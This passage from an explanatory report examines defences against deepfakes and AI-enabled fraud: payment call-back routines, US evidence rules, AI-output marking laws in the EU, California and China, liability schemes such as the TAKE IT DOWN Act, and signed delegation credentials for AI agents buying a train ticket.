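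None of these experiments trained people to ask who vouches for a recording, so the evidence for that norm is indirect. Warnings encourage suspicion without giving people a way to act on it. A better habit would lead to a check that someone can carry out.

### A transfer request by video

Companies have such a check for payments. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected fraud, then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. The call removed the employee's doubts, and the employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25 million). The employee had used video as Rini describes, to check a doubtful written message.

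A call-back routine treats the video call as a request and never as proof of who is asking:

1. The employee notes the amount, the account and the reason, then ends the call.
2. The employee finds the executive's number in a record that existed before the request, and ignores any number or link the caller supplied.
3. The employee calls that number and asks the executive to confirm the details.
4. A second person, who was not on the original call, checks the request independently, including whether the payee and the purpose make sense.
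5. The bank releases the money only after both people have approved it from separate accounts.

The second approver has to work independently. Suppose a convincing fake fools any given employee 10% of the time. If two approvers make separate checks and their errors are unrelated, both will be fooled 1% of the time. If they watch the same video call, the figure could be close to 10%. At Arup, a second approver on the call would have seen the same fake colleagues.

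| Attack | Does the routine stop it? |
|---|---|
| Fake face and voice, however good | Yes, because the call-back reaches the real executive |
| Falsified caller number | Yes, because the employee places a new call |
| Hacked email account that "confirms" the request | Yes, if nobody accepts email as confirmation |
| Altered number in the company directory | Only if the second approver uses a different record |
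| Hijacked phone line | Only if the second approver reaches the executive another way |
| Real executive whom a fraudster has deceived | Only if the second approver questions the purpose |
| Employee and second approver working together | No |

Better AI video doesn't make any of the attacks in the lower half of the table easier. For those, an attacker has to compromise a phone line, a directory or a person, which is harder to do in bulk than generating a face.

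A quicker check is to ask a question only the real person could answer. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive grew suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive and asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Such questions work well when improvised but are less reliable as a standing rule, because an attacker who has read the two people's messages may know the answer.

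Staff time is the main expense. Suppose checking a payment request takes $20 worth of it and 1 in 5,000 requests is fraudulent. The company then spends $100,000 on checks for each fraud it stops, which is worthwhile only if the average fraud would cost more than that. If 1 in 200 requests to pay a new account is fraudulent, the break-even figure for those requests falls to $4,000. It therefore makes sense to check every payment to a new or changed account, but only the larger payments to familiar ones. Fraudsters who learn the threshold will split their requests, so the company should apply it to the total for each payee.

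The routine also delays genuine deals when an executive is on a plane, and it fails if senior staff expect exceptions, so a junior employee has to be able to hang up on the finance chief without fear of punishment. But the routine takes only a few minutes of an honest executive's time. Rejecting unsigned video can do more harm, because an honest witness may have no other chance of being believed.

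### The burden of proof in court

Courts can't observe a past event for themselves, so they need rules for who has to prove what. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what that party claims. A witness who was in the room can vouch for a video of a bribe by testifying that it shows what happened. For security camera footage of an event nobody witnessed, the party can instead show that the camera system produces accurate results.

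The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the video authentic, and the jury then decides whether it is. A judge who thinks a video is probably fake may still have to let the jury see it. Since 2017, Rule 902 has also let a qualified person certify in writing that a system produced a record accurately, or that a copy matches the original, typically by comparing hashes.

Defendants have already tried to exploit doubts about whether evidence is real. Guy Reffitt faced charges of bringing a handgun to the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, his lawyer argued that evidence in the case might be AI-generated. But the jury convicted him. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a California case about a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not accept in 2023 that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, partly because he is often a target of deepfakes.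 The judge called the argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they said on camera.

The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted Rule 901(c) for disputes over whether AI fabricated an item of evidence. The party claiming fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. Pointing out that deepfakes exist would not be enough. If the challenger meets this requirement, the party offering the item would have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual.

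Under the draft, denying a recording without evidence would achieve nothing, but victims of actual fakes would still have some protection. Much depends on how much evidence the first step requires. If one detector's score were enough, anyone could run a genuine video through several tools and submit the result that most strongly suggested a fake. The 96.9% rating of Netanyahu's clip shows how easily that could work. If judges required a forensic expert, a defendant who couldn't afford one might never get past the first step, even if the recording was fabricated. A sensible judge would probably accept a detector's score only alongside other evidence, such as a missing original file or proof that the person in the recording was elsewhere.

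A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers output that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as software's estimate of a car's speed from video. If a party offers such output without an expert witness, it would have to meet the standard for expert testimony whenever the same conclusion from a human would. The court would ask whether the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. It doesn't address deepfakes directly, but it could apply if a party wanted to show a jury a detector's score without an expert to explain it.

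Neither rule is in force in December 2026. The federal judiciary published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and closed the comment period on 16 February 2026. An amendment then needs approval from further committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress has time to block it, so Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027. The committee held Rule 901(c) back in case deepfake disputes became common enough to need it. States set their own rules, and since August 2025 Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that their evidence is authentic.

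Existing court powers were enough to deal with faked evidence in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute. In September 2025 the judge dismissed the case after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. The judge had noticed the witness's flat voice and repeated expressions, flaws that a better generator would not have left.

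## Legal duties to mark AI output and liability for harm

The plaintiffs in *Mendones* lost their case because they gave the court false evidence. The rule they broke covers every kind of forgery, so they would also have lost if they had hired an actor to play the witness. Many newer laws on synthetic media instead impose a marking duty, which requires AI providers to make their output identifiable as AI-made. A provider can break such a law with a picture that harms nobody, and fraudsters can still do a lot of harm with correctly marked output.

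### What an enforcer has to prove

Suppose a regulator finds an unmarked video of a minister taking a bribe and suspects that an AI company failed to mark it. The regulator has to show that AI made the video, and with no mark to read, it has to rely on a detector. It then has to identify whose system produced the video and show that the company never applied a mark, since whoever posted the video may have removed one. The regulator could easily fail at every step.

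Testing products works much better. An inspector can open an account with a known AI company, generate 100 pictures and check each one for a mark, with no need for a detector because the pictures are known to be AI-made. Rijsbosch and colleagues did much the same in September 2026 and found verifiable manifests on the output of six out of ten tools. A marking duty is therefore fairly easy to enforce against a company with an office and a public product, but close to unenforceable against somebody running a modified model at home.

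Under a rule against harm, a fraud victim has to show that money left an account because of a deception. A minister depicted taking a bribe has to show reputational damage, and may also have to show that the bribe never happened. Neither has to prove that AI was involved, so better generators don't make the legal test any harder to meet. The usual difficulty is finding somebody who can be sued or fined.

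### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The most far-reaching marking duty is in Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. It requires AI providers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI made or altered them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input.

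Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use AI systems. According to the European Commission, deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer, so a deepfake video made over a private grudge may fall outside this duty.

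Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking. That grace period has ended. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the amendment applies the lower of the two to companies just above the size limit for small businesses.

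The details are in a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). A summary by the law firm Morais Leitão, *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), reports that the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July and that a board of member state representatives agreed the next day. Companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while others have to persuade each national authority separately. But signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the amendment states that codes like this one create no legal presumption in a company's favour. If the Commission judges the Code inadequate, it can now impose common rules instead. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft,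 Mistral and OpenAI.

Bontcheva and colleagues accept that no single technique meets all four requirements for most content that can spread online. The Code's signatories therefore have to apply two layers, a signed record in the file and a hidden watermark. IPTC (2026) says that only C2PA meets the Code's criteria for the signed record, though the Code doesn't name it. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. Fingerprints and stored logs are optional and aren't enough on their own.

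Signatories must also offer a free tool for reading their marks, although smaller companies may charge very heavy users. Users can download a signed copy of each result, with a hash of the file and the time of the check. A judge can use this copy to confirm that the tool gave that result for that file, which a screenshot can't prove.

### Where the European duty is weakest

The Code does much less about marks that users remove and models that companies don't control. Signatories have to forbid users from deliberately removing the signed records, but the drafters acknowledge that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed". For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough. Signatories also promise not to sell or advertise tools for getting round the marks, but this doesn't bind sellers who haven't signed. The drafters considered requiring software that recognises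 a company's output after someone has stripped the marks, but judged it too immature.

Even a company that complies may sell unmarked output. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* announced the French AI company's marking system on 2 December 2026, the day the grace period ended. Marking is always on in Vibe, Mistral's assistant, but off by default for developers who build their own products on its models, because some of them may want to use a different marking system. This is reasonable, since those developers then have the duty to mark, but a regulator has to check each of their products as well as Mistral's own.

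Some human work will also carry marks. Mistral warns that its checking tool may flag a whole document when AI wrote only part of it, and sometimes flags text with no watermark. A school or employer that treats a mark as proof of cheating will therefore punish some people for permitted help with their own writing.

WITNESS (2026) raised both open models and privacy in its comments on the Code's second draft. It argued that general data protection law was not enough for signed records, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in them. The final text encourages companies to leave out sensitive details, and to keep any that a user asks for separate from the AI disclosure. This only partly solves the problem, because the worst exposure may come from default settings that nobody checks. Techdirt retells a WITNESS scenario in which editing software adds a filmmaker's name to every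 export without her knowledge. She sends a clip of a workplace confrontation to a press freedom group, believing she is anonymous, but the file contains her name.

Companies are starting to share marks, so fact-checkers may need fewer separate tools to read them. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies working with Google on AI transparency tools such as SynthID.

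### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act places duties on AI providers, platforms and camera makers. Young and colleagues described these duties in January 2026, when legislators were still amending the Act. AI providers have to put a hidden disclosure in their output that gives the provider's name, the system's version and the date. They also have to offer users a visible label and give the public a tool for checking content. The duties for platforms follow in 2027 and those for camera makers in 2028.

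| Law | Who has the duty | What they have to do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI providers | Mark output so that software can recognise it | August 2026, or December 2026 for older systems |
| EU AI Act | Professional users of AI | Disclose deepfakes and some text on public matters | August 2026 |
| California | AI providers | Add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one, supply a checking tool | August 2026 |
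| California | Large online platforms | Look for provenance data, keep it where feasible and show it to users | January 2027 |
| California | Sites that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the disclosures | January 2027 |
| California | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer owners the option of adding provenance data | January 2028 |

The duty on hosting sites addresses a gap that the European Code largely leaves open. A regulator can't search every home computer for an unmarked model, but it can write to the few large sites where most people download models. This will make unmarked models harder to find. It does nothing about copies that people already have, though, and a host abroad may ignore the regulator.

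Two of California's rules also concern authentic content. Platforms have to show users when reliable provenance data indicates that a camera or other device captured an item, and camera makers have to offer a way to add such data. The camera rule covers only devices produced from 2028 onwards, and owners can choose whether to add the data. Old phones will outnumber compliant ones for years, so a missing signature will remain weak evidence that a picture is fake well into the 2030s, at least for pictures from ordinary people.

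China's deep synthesis rules require AI services to label output that could mislead the public and to keep logs, and they forbid anyone to delete or hide the labels. Further rules, in force since September 2025, require both a visible and a hidden label, and require platforms to check uploads. If a platform finds no hidden label but its own tools detect signs of AI, it has to mark the item as suspected AI content. The law therefore relies partly on detection, which produces false positives. The jewellery pictures that Southern Metropolis Daily posted show how little a platform may catch once somebody has removed the labels from a file.

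### Whether to require marks that people can remove

California law requires AI disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only to the extent that this is feasible. Young and colleagues object that it is not technically feasible. Novices can erase visible marks with ordinary AI tools, and removal studies support the objection for hidden marks. Because of the feasibility limit, a company can probably still comply by using a good watermark, even if experts know how to remove it. The more realistic worry is that nobody will know how good the watermark has to be until a court decides.

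Young and colleagues are more convincing about the duty on platforms. The law requires platforms to read provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications, some of which have no signature. If a platform has to display a forged unsigned record, people who trust the platform may be more likely to believe the forgery. Legislators could fix this by limiting the duty to signed data, or by requiring platforms to show clearly which records are secure.

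The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* also gives the case for imperfect marks. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, said that if the whole industry adopted Microsoft's approach, it would be significantly harder to deceive the public. States and other sophisticated actors would still get round it, but Farid thinks it would deal with a large share of misleading content. (Microsoft itself made no commitment to follow its own recommendations on all its platforms.)

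Farid and the Microsoft researchers may disagree less than they seem to, because the value of a marking duty depends on whether one counts deceptive pictures or the harm they do. Suppose that careless people with mainstream tools make 900 of every 1,000 deceptive pictures, and skilled people who avoid marks make the other 100. If platforms label 61% of the careless ones, as they did in the September 2026 upload test, they label 549 of the 1,000. But if each skilled fake does 20 times as much harm as a careless one, the labelled pictures account for only about 19% of the harm. Labelling more than half the pictures is a good reason to require marks, which are cheap for a company to add, but they would miss too much of the harm to be relied on for elections or fraud.

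### How large a penalty has to be

A rule against harm has its own weakness, which is that wrongdoers often escape. Somebody who expects to gain $1,000 from a fake, and has a 2% chance of being identified, will lose on average only if the penalty is more than $50,000. In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of being identified:

| Chance of being identified | Penalty needed to cancel a $1,000 gain |
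|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 |
| 2% | $50,000 |
| 0.5% | $200,000 |

Most people who make fakes for $1,000 can't pay $50,000. If a wrongdoer has only $5,000 to lose, a 2% chance of losing it is worth $100, and raising the official penalty to $5 million changes nothing. The law would need to identify at least 20% of such people to deter them with money alone. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it has the same problem with people nobody finds. (The calculation also assumes that wrongdoers weigh up their chances, which a teenager sharing a fake nude probably doesn't.)

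Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and do too much of the risky activity, because others bear part of the loss. They also have less reason to buy insurance. Possible remedies include requiring insurance, regulating the activity directly, and making another party liable who has money and some control over the wrongdoer.

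For synthetic media, that other party is usually an intermediary, meaning a platform, bank, host or other business through which content or a transaction passes. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman set out when it makes sense to hold such a business liable for failing to stop somebody else's wrongdoing:

- Realistic penalties leave too many of the wrongdoers undeterred.
- The business has too little reason of its own to step in.
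- It can stop the wrongdoing reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want, and they can't simply use a competitor.
- It can recognise the wrongdoing at a reasonable cost.

Enforcing a law requires an easy way to recognise wrongdoing, which could bring back the reliance on AI detection. A law that fined platforms for every unlabelled AI video would require them to identify AI video, which nobody can do reliably, and they would respond by labelling or blocking a lot of real footage. Fining platforms for ignoring a victim's complaint avoids this problem, because the victim has already recognised the wrong.

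### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), people who post such images can face criminal penalties, while platforms face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The Act covers most websites, apps and online services that host user posts.

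A victim, or somebody acting for them, sends the platform a signed request. The request must identify the image, give contact details and, according to the National Law Review, briefly state a good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act, describes these as known identical copies. An exact hash can find them, but if somebody crops the image and reposts it, the victim may have to send another request.

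The FTC chairman says in a public message that the Act covers intimate images "including those that are AI-generated". A leaked real photograph and an AI-generated fake lead to the same request and the same deadline. The platform therefore never has to work out whether AI made the picture, and the Act would work equally well if every detector and watermark failed.

The penalty is also large enough to matter. If handling a request costs a platform $20 in staff time and the penalty for ignoring it is $53,088, ignoring it costs more on average when the FTC has more than about a 1 in 2,650 chance of catching the platform. Platforms are far easier to find than anonymous posters, and many can pay.

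The FTC (2026) announced that enforcement began on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. The agency also wrote to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) reports that the agency told the companies to comply immediately or face legal action. The FTC's template for the letters states that they were not a formal finding that anyone had broken the law. Four months later, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). This shows that the agency is active, but data on removal times, and probably a contested case, are needed to show whether victims are better off.

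### Removing too much

The same penalty that makes platforms act also encourages them to remove lawful pictures. Suppose a platform earns $1 from keeping a picture up and thinks there is a 1% chance that the FTC would punish it for wrongly refusing a request. If the request is valid, refusing costs the platform about $531 on average. The platform therefore does best to remove the picture whenever the request seems to have more than about a 0.2% chance of being valid, which means complying even when it is 99.5% sure the request is bogus.

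The Act adds to this pressure by protecting platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. It also gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to object. A right of reply and a penalty for knowingly false requests would reduce the imbalance with little burden on real victims, who would seldom have to fear either.

Excessive removal is easier to accept for intimate images than for other material, because few intimate images contribute to public debate. If the law gave politicians the same 48-hour procedure for videos of bribery, corrupt officials would use it. Under that law, the people filmed in the Cyprus video could have demanded its removal, and a platform applying the calculation above would have taken it down.

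### Liability for tools and likenesses

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. For suppliers, the ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers general systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system in order to make such material.

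An inspector can enforce the ban on suppliers by testing the app, as with a marking duty. But the ban targets the harm, so a nudify app can't avoid it by watermarking its pictures. The ban will work least well against people who already have a suitable model on their own computers. The ban on use applies only to deployers, so it generally doesn't cover people who use such a model for purely personal purposes, though other laws, including criminal law, may.

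Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025. Its amendment to copyright law would let people object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or body without consent, whether or not the imitation is sexual. They could have it removed and seek compensation under the ordinary rules. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death. There would be exceptions for parody, satire and similar uses.

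A right against imitations of one's likeness means victims don't have to prove damage to their reputation, but it doesn't entirely avoid the detection problem. If the person who posted a video insists it is real, the court has to decide whether it is an imitation before the right applies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids this dispute by covering both real and fake images. A likeness law can't do the same without giving people control over genuine footage of themselves, which would make much of journalism impossible.

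### Refunds for payment fraud

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money from one UK account to another, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's firm pays the customer and recovers half from the firm that received the payment. Firms can refuse if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, and can deduct up to £100. The same rule applies whether the fraudster used a cloned voice, a human accomplice or a text message.

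Splitting the cost of refunds gives the receiving firm a much stronger reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. Suppose its accounts receive 100 frauds a year averaging £2,000 each, so its half of the refunds comes to £100,000. If better checks on new accounts would halve the number of frauds, the firm should be willing to pay up to £50,000 a year for those checks. It can also look at how money moves through an account, which doesn't require seeing the fake video.

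Early results are good for victims, but the scheme's effect on fraud is unclear. The Payment Systems Regulator, which designed the scheme, reported that victims got back 86% of the money in covered claims in the first three months. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, reported that losses to this type of fraud were 12% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell. Fraudsters still keep what they steal, and some may have moved to fewer, larger frauds. Some customers may also take less care when they expect a refund. UK Finance's figure for losses includes payments abroad, which the scheme doesn't cover, so it is too early to conclude that shared liability doesn't deter fraud.

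Such a scheme would have paid Arup nothing, since it covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities. This limit makes sense, because a large company can introduce a call-back routine more cheaply than its bank can question every transfer.

Fraudsters depend on advertising platforms as well as banks. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to update its rule on impersonating companies and government bodies, or to take other action against advertising practices that may spread these scams, according to Newsroom America. A platform that sells an advertisement with a fake celebrity knows who paid for it, which makes it a better candidate for liability than a platform that only hosts a stranger's post.

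### Makers abroad and protected speech

Making intermediaries liable helps when the maker of a fake is anonymous or abroad, but only if regulators can reach the intermediary. A nudify site can ignore the FTC's letters if its host country does not cooperate with the agency. Regulators then have to turn to the businesses the site depends on, such as app stores, advertisers and payment companies. Each step away from the wrongdoing increases the risk of blocking something lawful. Fakes sent in private messages are even harder to police, because no public platform can see them.

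People who pass on a fake are easier to find than its maker. Agnimitra Paul shared the Basu clip under her own name, and many legal systems hold people responsible for defamatory claims they repeat. In the US, however, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects both platforms and users from civil liability for passing on what somebody else created, so a victim of a non-sexual deepfake usually can't sue the platform.

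Free speech protections limit what legislators can do about political fakes. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to let the government punish speech only because it is false. Laws against fraud and defamation are constitutional because they require more than falsehood, such as a loss or an injured person. In 2024 California passed two laws against deceptive election content, one for platforms and one for people who distribute it. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case brought by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. The judge ruled that the platform law conflicted with Section 230 and that the other violated the First Amendment.

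This favours rules against specific harms over general rules against deception. The EU's ban on nudify systems takes this approach. The EU justifies the ban as closely tailored because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who haven't consented.

### When falsity is the question

Intimate images and payment fraud are the easiest cases for a harm rule because the court doesn't have to decide whether the event in a video happened. It does have to decide that when a minister sues over a clip showing bribery. In the US, somebody who sues over a claim about a matter of public concern generally has to prove that the claim is false. A public official also has to show that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

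Outside evidence is sometimes enough to show that a clip is fake. If the clip includes a date, a building or a broadcaster's name, the minister has something to disprove. An undated clip of two people in an ordinary office offers almost nothing to disprove, because the minister can't produce an alibi without knowing the date. The minister then has to rely on forensic examination of the file, so the harm rule still depends on detection. A signed original could settle the matter in the publisher's favour if the video is genuine, but if it is fake, the minister has no original to produce.

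English law instead requires the publisher to prove that a defamatory claim is substantially true. This would help the minister if a newspaper carelessly repeated an anonymous fake, but it would equally help a guilty minister if the newspaper's source had filmed a real bribe and was too frightened to testify. Neither rule is clearly better, and a country should probably choose between them based on whether fabricated or concealed scandals are the greater threat.

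### False signatures and stripped records

Signed provenance can make liability easier to enforce, because a signature can often be traced to the signer. If someone who signs a fake as a camera photograph has an 80% chance of being identified, a $1,250 penalty offsets a $1,000 gain on average. If the chance is 2%, the penalty would have to be $50,000. A company that knowingly signs false statements also risks losing its certificate and its reputation.

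Liability for every false signature would be too broad. A photographer whose camera clock is a day slow signs a false date, and Nikon's customers did nothing wrong when the Z6 III signed pictures that it hadn't taken. A sensible rule would punish people who knowingly sign a false statement, and would hold manufacturers responsible for failing to take reasonable care of keys and software. Making manufacturers pay for every successful attack would encourage better security, but it might also deter smaller camera makers from offering signing.

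Privacy also limits liability, because a court can trace a false signature only if somebody can link it to a device or person. With the BBS and zero-knowledge designs, not even the issuer can make that link, so a design that fully protects a frightened witness also protects people who sign false material. One possible solution is for a news agency to check its members and accept responsibility for what they sign, so that victims can sue the agency.

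Removing provenance is harder to punish fairly. US copyright law allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for deliberately removing or falsifying information about who owns a work, but only if this is connected with copyright infringement. Someone who removes the manifest from their own AI picture infringes nobody's copyright. A broader ban would have to exempt people who remove a record to protect a source, and would be hard to enforce because a file whose manifest was removed looks the same as one that never had a manifest.

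Such a rule is much easier to enforce against platforms. An inspector can upload a signed photograph, download it again and check whether the manifest is still there, as journalists and researchers have already done. The test costs almost nothing and doesn't require guessing whether AI made the picture. Enforcing the rule against platforms also addresses the biggest cause of lost records, since they strip far more manifests than forgers do. California's duty to keep provenance data may therefore be more enforceable than its demand for permanent marks, provided that regulators run the test and don't accept "not feasible" from a company whose competitors preserve the data.

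## Signed identity and permission for AI agents

A photograph's manifest is worth keeping because it can connect a copy to the original recording. An action has no such original. If a traveller and an AI agent each order a train ticket, the railway receives two real orders, even if it can show that software placed one of them.

A railway that receives an order from an AI agent needs to know who is placing it, which principal (the person or company the agent acts for) it is for, and whether that principal permitted it. People and companies can sign statements about each of these. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal, suggested attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases. An identifier could point to a particular agent or only show that some agent was involved. Later proposals add the principal's permission, which matters more than an identifier to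 a seller that wants to be paid.

### Buying one train ticket

Suppose a traveller wants an agent to buy a Friday morning ticket from Boston to New York for less than $80. The purchase below combines parts of several proposals.

The traveller's phone displays the terms: one ticket, this route, Friday before noon, under $80, from the railway's own shop, valid until Thursday night. The traveller approves them with a fingerprint, and the phone signs them with a private key. The resulting delegation credential includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the credential can't use it without the agent's private key.

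Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain in *IDs for AI Systems* that a signature on an agent's ID is not enough, because an attacker could attach a genuine, unchanged ID to a different agent. They therefore want each ID to belong to one instance, roughly a single user's session with an AI system, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one.

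*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes building delegation credentials on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people sign in to one service with an account from another and give apps limited access to their accounts. A shop could then verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for and what it may do. The paper distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The shop would need a global identifier because it can't see the agent company's internal records.

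Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called mandates. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes the first version, in which separate mandates recorded what the user wanted, what was in the cart and the permission to pay. Version 0.2 has Checkout and Payment Mandates. An open mandate can set limits in advance, and software checks those limits when it verifies the closed mandate for the actual purchase. Nawrocki (2026) writes in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the newer version lets an agent buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, without the user there to approve.

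The agent now finds a $76 ticket and sends the railway a signed order. Most websites recognise automated visitors by the name they give or the network address they use, but anyone can copy a name, and cloud companies rent out the same addresses to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a replacement known as Web Bot Auth. The company that provides the agent publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address, so the website can fetch the keys and check the signature without any earlier contact with the company.

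The minimum signature under Web Bot Auth is too weak for a purchase. It only has to cover the name of the website, so anyone who obtains a signed request can reuse the signature for a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major's draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent buying a ticket should also sign the exact page address and a hash of the order. The draft allows this but doesn't require it, because most automated visits only read pages.

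When the order arrives, the railway's software checks the signature against the company's published keys and confirms that the agent holds the private key that matches the credential. It then compares the order with the traveller's terms. A $76 ticket passes, but an $85 ticket fails even if the signatures are valid. Finally, the software checks whether the traveller has cancelled the permission.

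Cancellation is the least developed of these checks. Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism. A company can remove a stolen key from its published list, but websites will keep accepting the key until they refresh their copies, which can take 24 hours in the draft's example. Credentials that expire quickly partly solve this, because a thief can do much less with permission to buy one ticket by Thursday night than with a card number that works for three years.

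The railway charges $76 and returns a signed receipt containing hashes of the order and the credential. If the traveller later denies authorising an agent, the railway can produce the credential. If the railway had charged $95, the traveller could point to the $80 limit. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), AP2 already returns receipts. The traveller's phone or bank should also keep a copy, so that nobody has to rely on a hijacked agent's record of what it did.

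### How far the proposals have got

Payment companies have moved fastest. Besides AP2, *Provable Authority* lists a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants authenticate agents. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced that it would develop common standards, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The alliance says members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group writing the payment specifications. With both card networks and Google involved, shops may eventually need to support only one system, but the work was still under way in late 2026.

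NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies how agents should prove their authority and how to keep tamper-proof logs, and received more than 600 responses. Galluzzo's (2026) listing for a talk that November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still described the demonstration project as planned. The project will begin with agents that companies use internally. Its first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover the traveller's agent dealing with the railway.

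| Stage of the purchase | What somebody signs | Proposals | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller gives permission | The terms and the agent's key | AP2, Verifiable Intent, OAuth extensions | AP2 at version 0.2, common standard in progress |
| The agent places the order | The request | Web Bot Auth, Trusted Agent Protocol, agent IDs | Web Bot Auth a working draft, agent IDs a research proposal |
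| The railway checks the order | Nothing new | AP2 for the limits | No revocation in Web Bot Auth |
| Both sides keep a record | The completed purchase | AP2 receipts | NIST still gathering views on secure logs |

### Refusing an unsigned request

When an agent requests an action, the recipient can require a signature before carrying it out, a large advantage that signing lacks for media. Under Web Bot Auth, a railway can answer an unsigned order with an error message that asks for a signature, and an honest agent can sign the order and resend it within seconds. Nobody can do this for footage already shot, and a viewer who comes across an unsigned video has already seen it and has to guess why it has no signature.

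The railway can also refuse an unsigned request without treating the missing signature as evidence of fraud, just as a bank returns an unsigned cheque without concluding that the customer is a forger. Meunier and Major insist that a website's operator can learn nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, not even whether the sender is a person or a program. One railway can introduce a rule against unsigned requests by itself, whereas unsigned photographs become suspicious only when nearly everyone signs.

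But people who book through a web browser don't sign their orders either. If the railway accepts unsigned orders from people, an agent can use the ordinary website and pass as a person. To refuse only the unsigned agents, the railway would again have to detect which customers are agents. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to separate people from software, are already unreliable.

A service can avoid this in two ways. It can require everyone to sign, as a bank does when customers must approve transfers with a key on their phone. Or it can create a separate channel for agents and make it attractive to use. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests tighter limits on the human channel and looser ones on the agent channel. If the railway's website limits each account to four tickets a day, a travel agency whose agent needs 400 would have to run 100 accounts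 or sign its orders, and signing is much less trouble. But a traveller who wants one ticket never reaches the limit, so their agent has no reason to identify itself.

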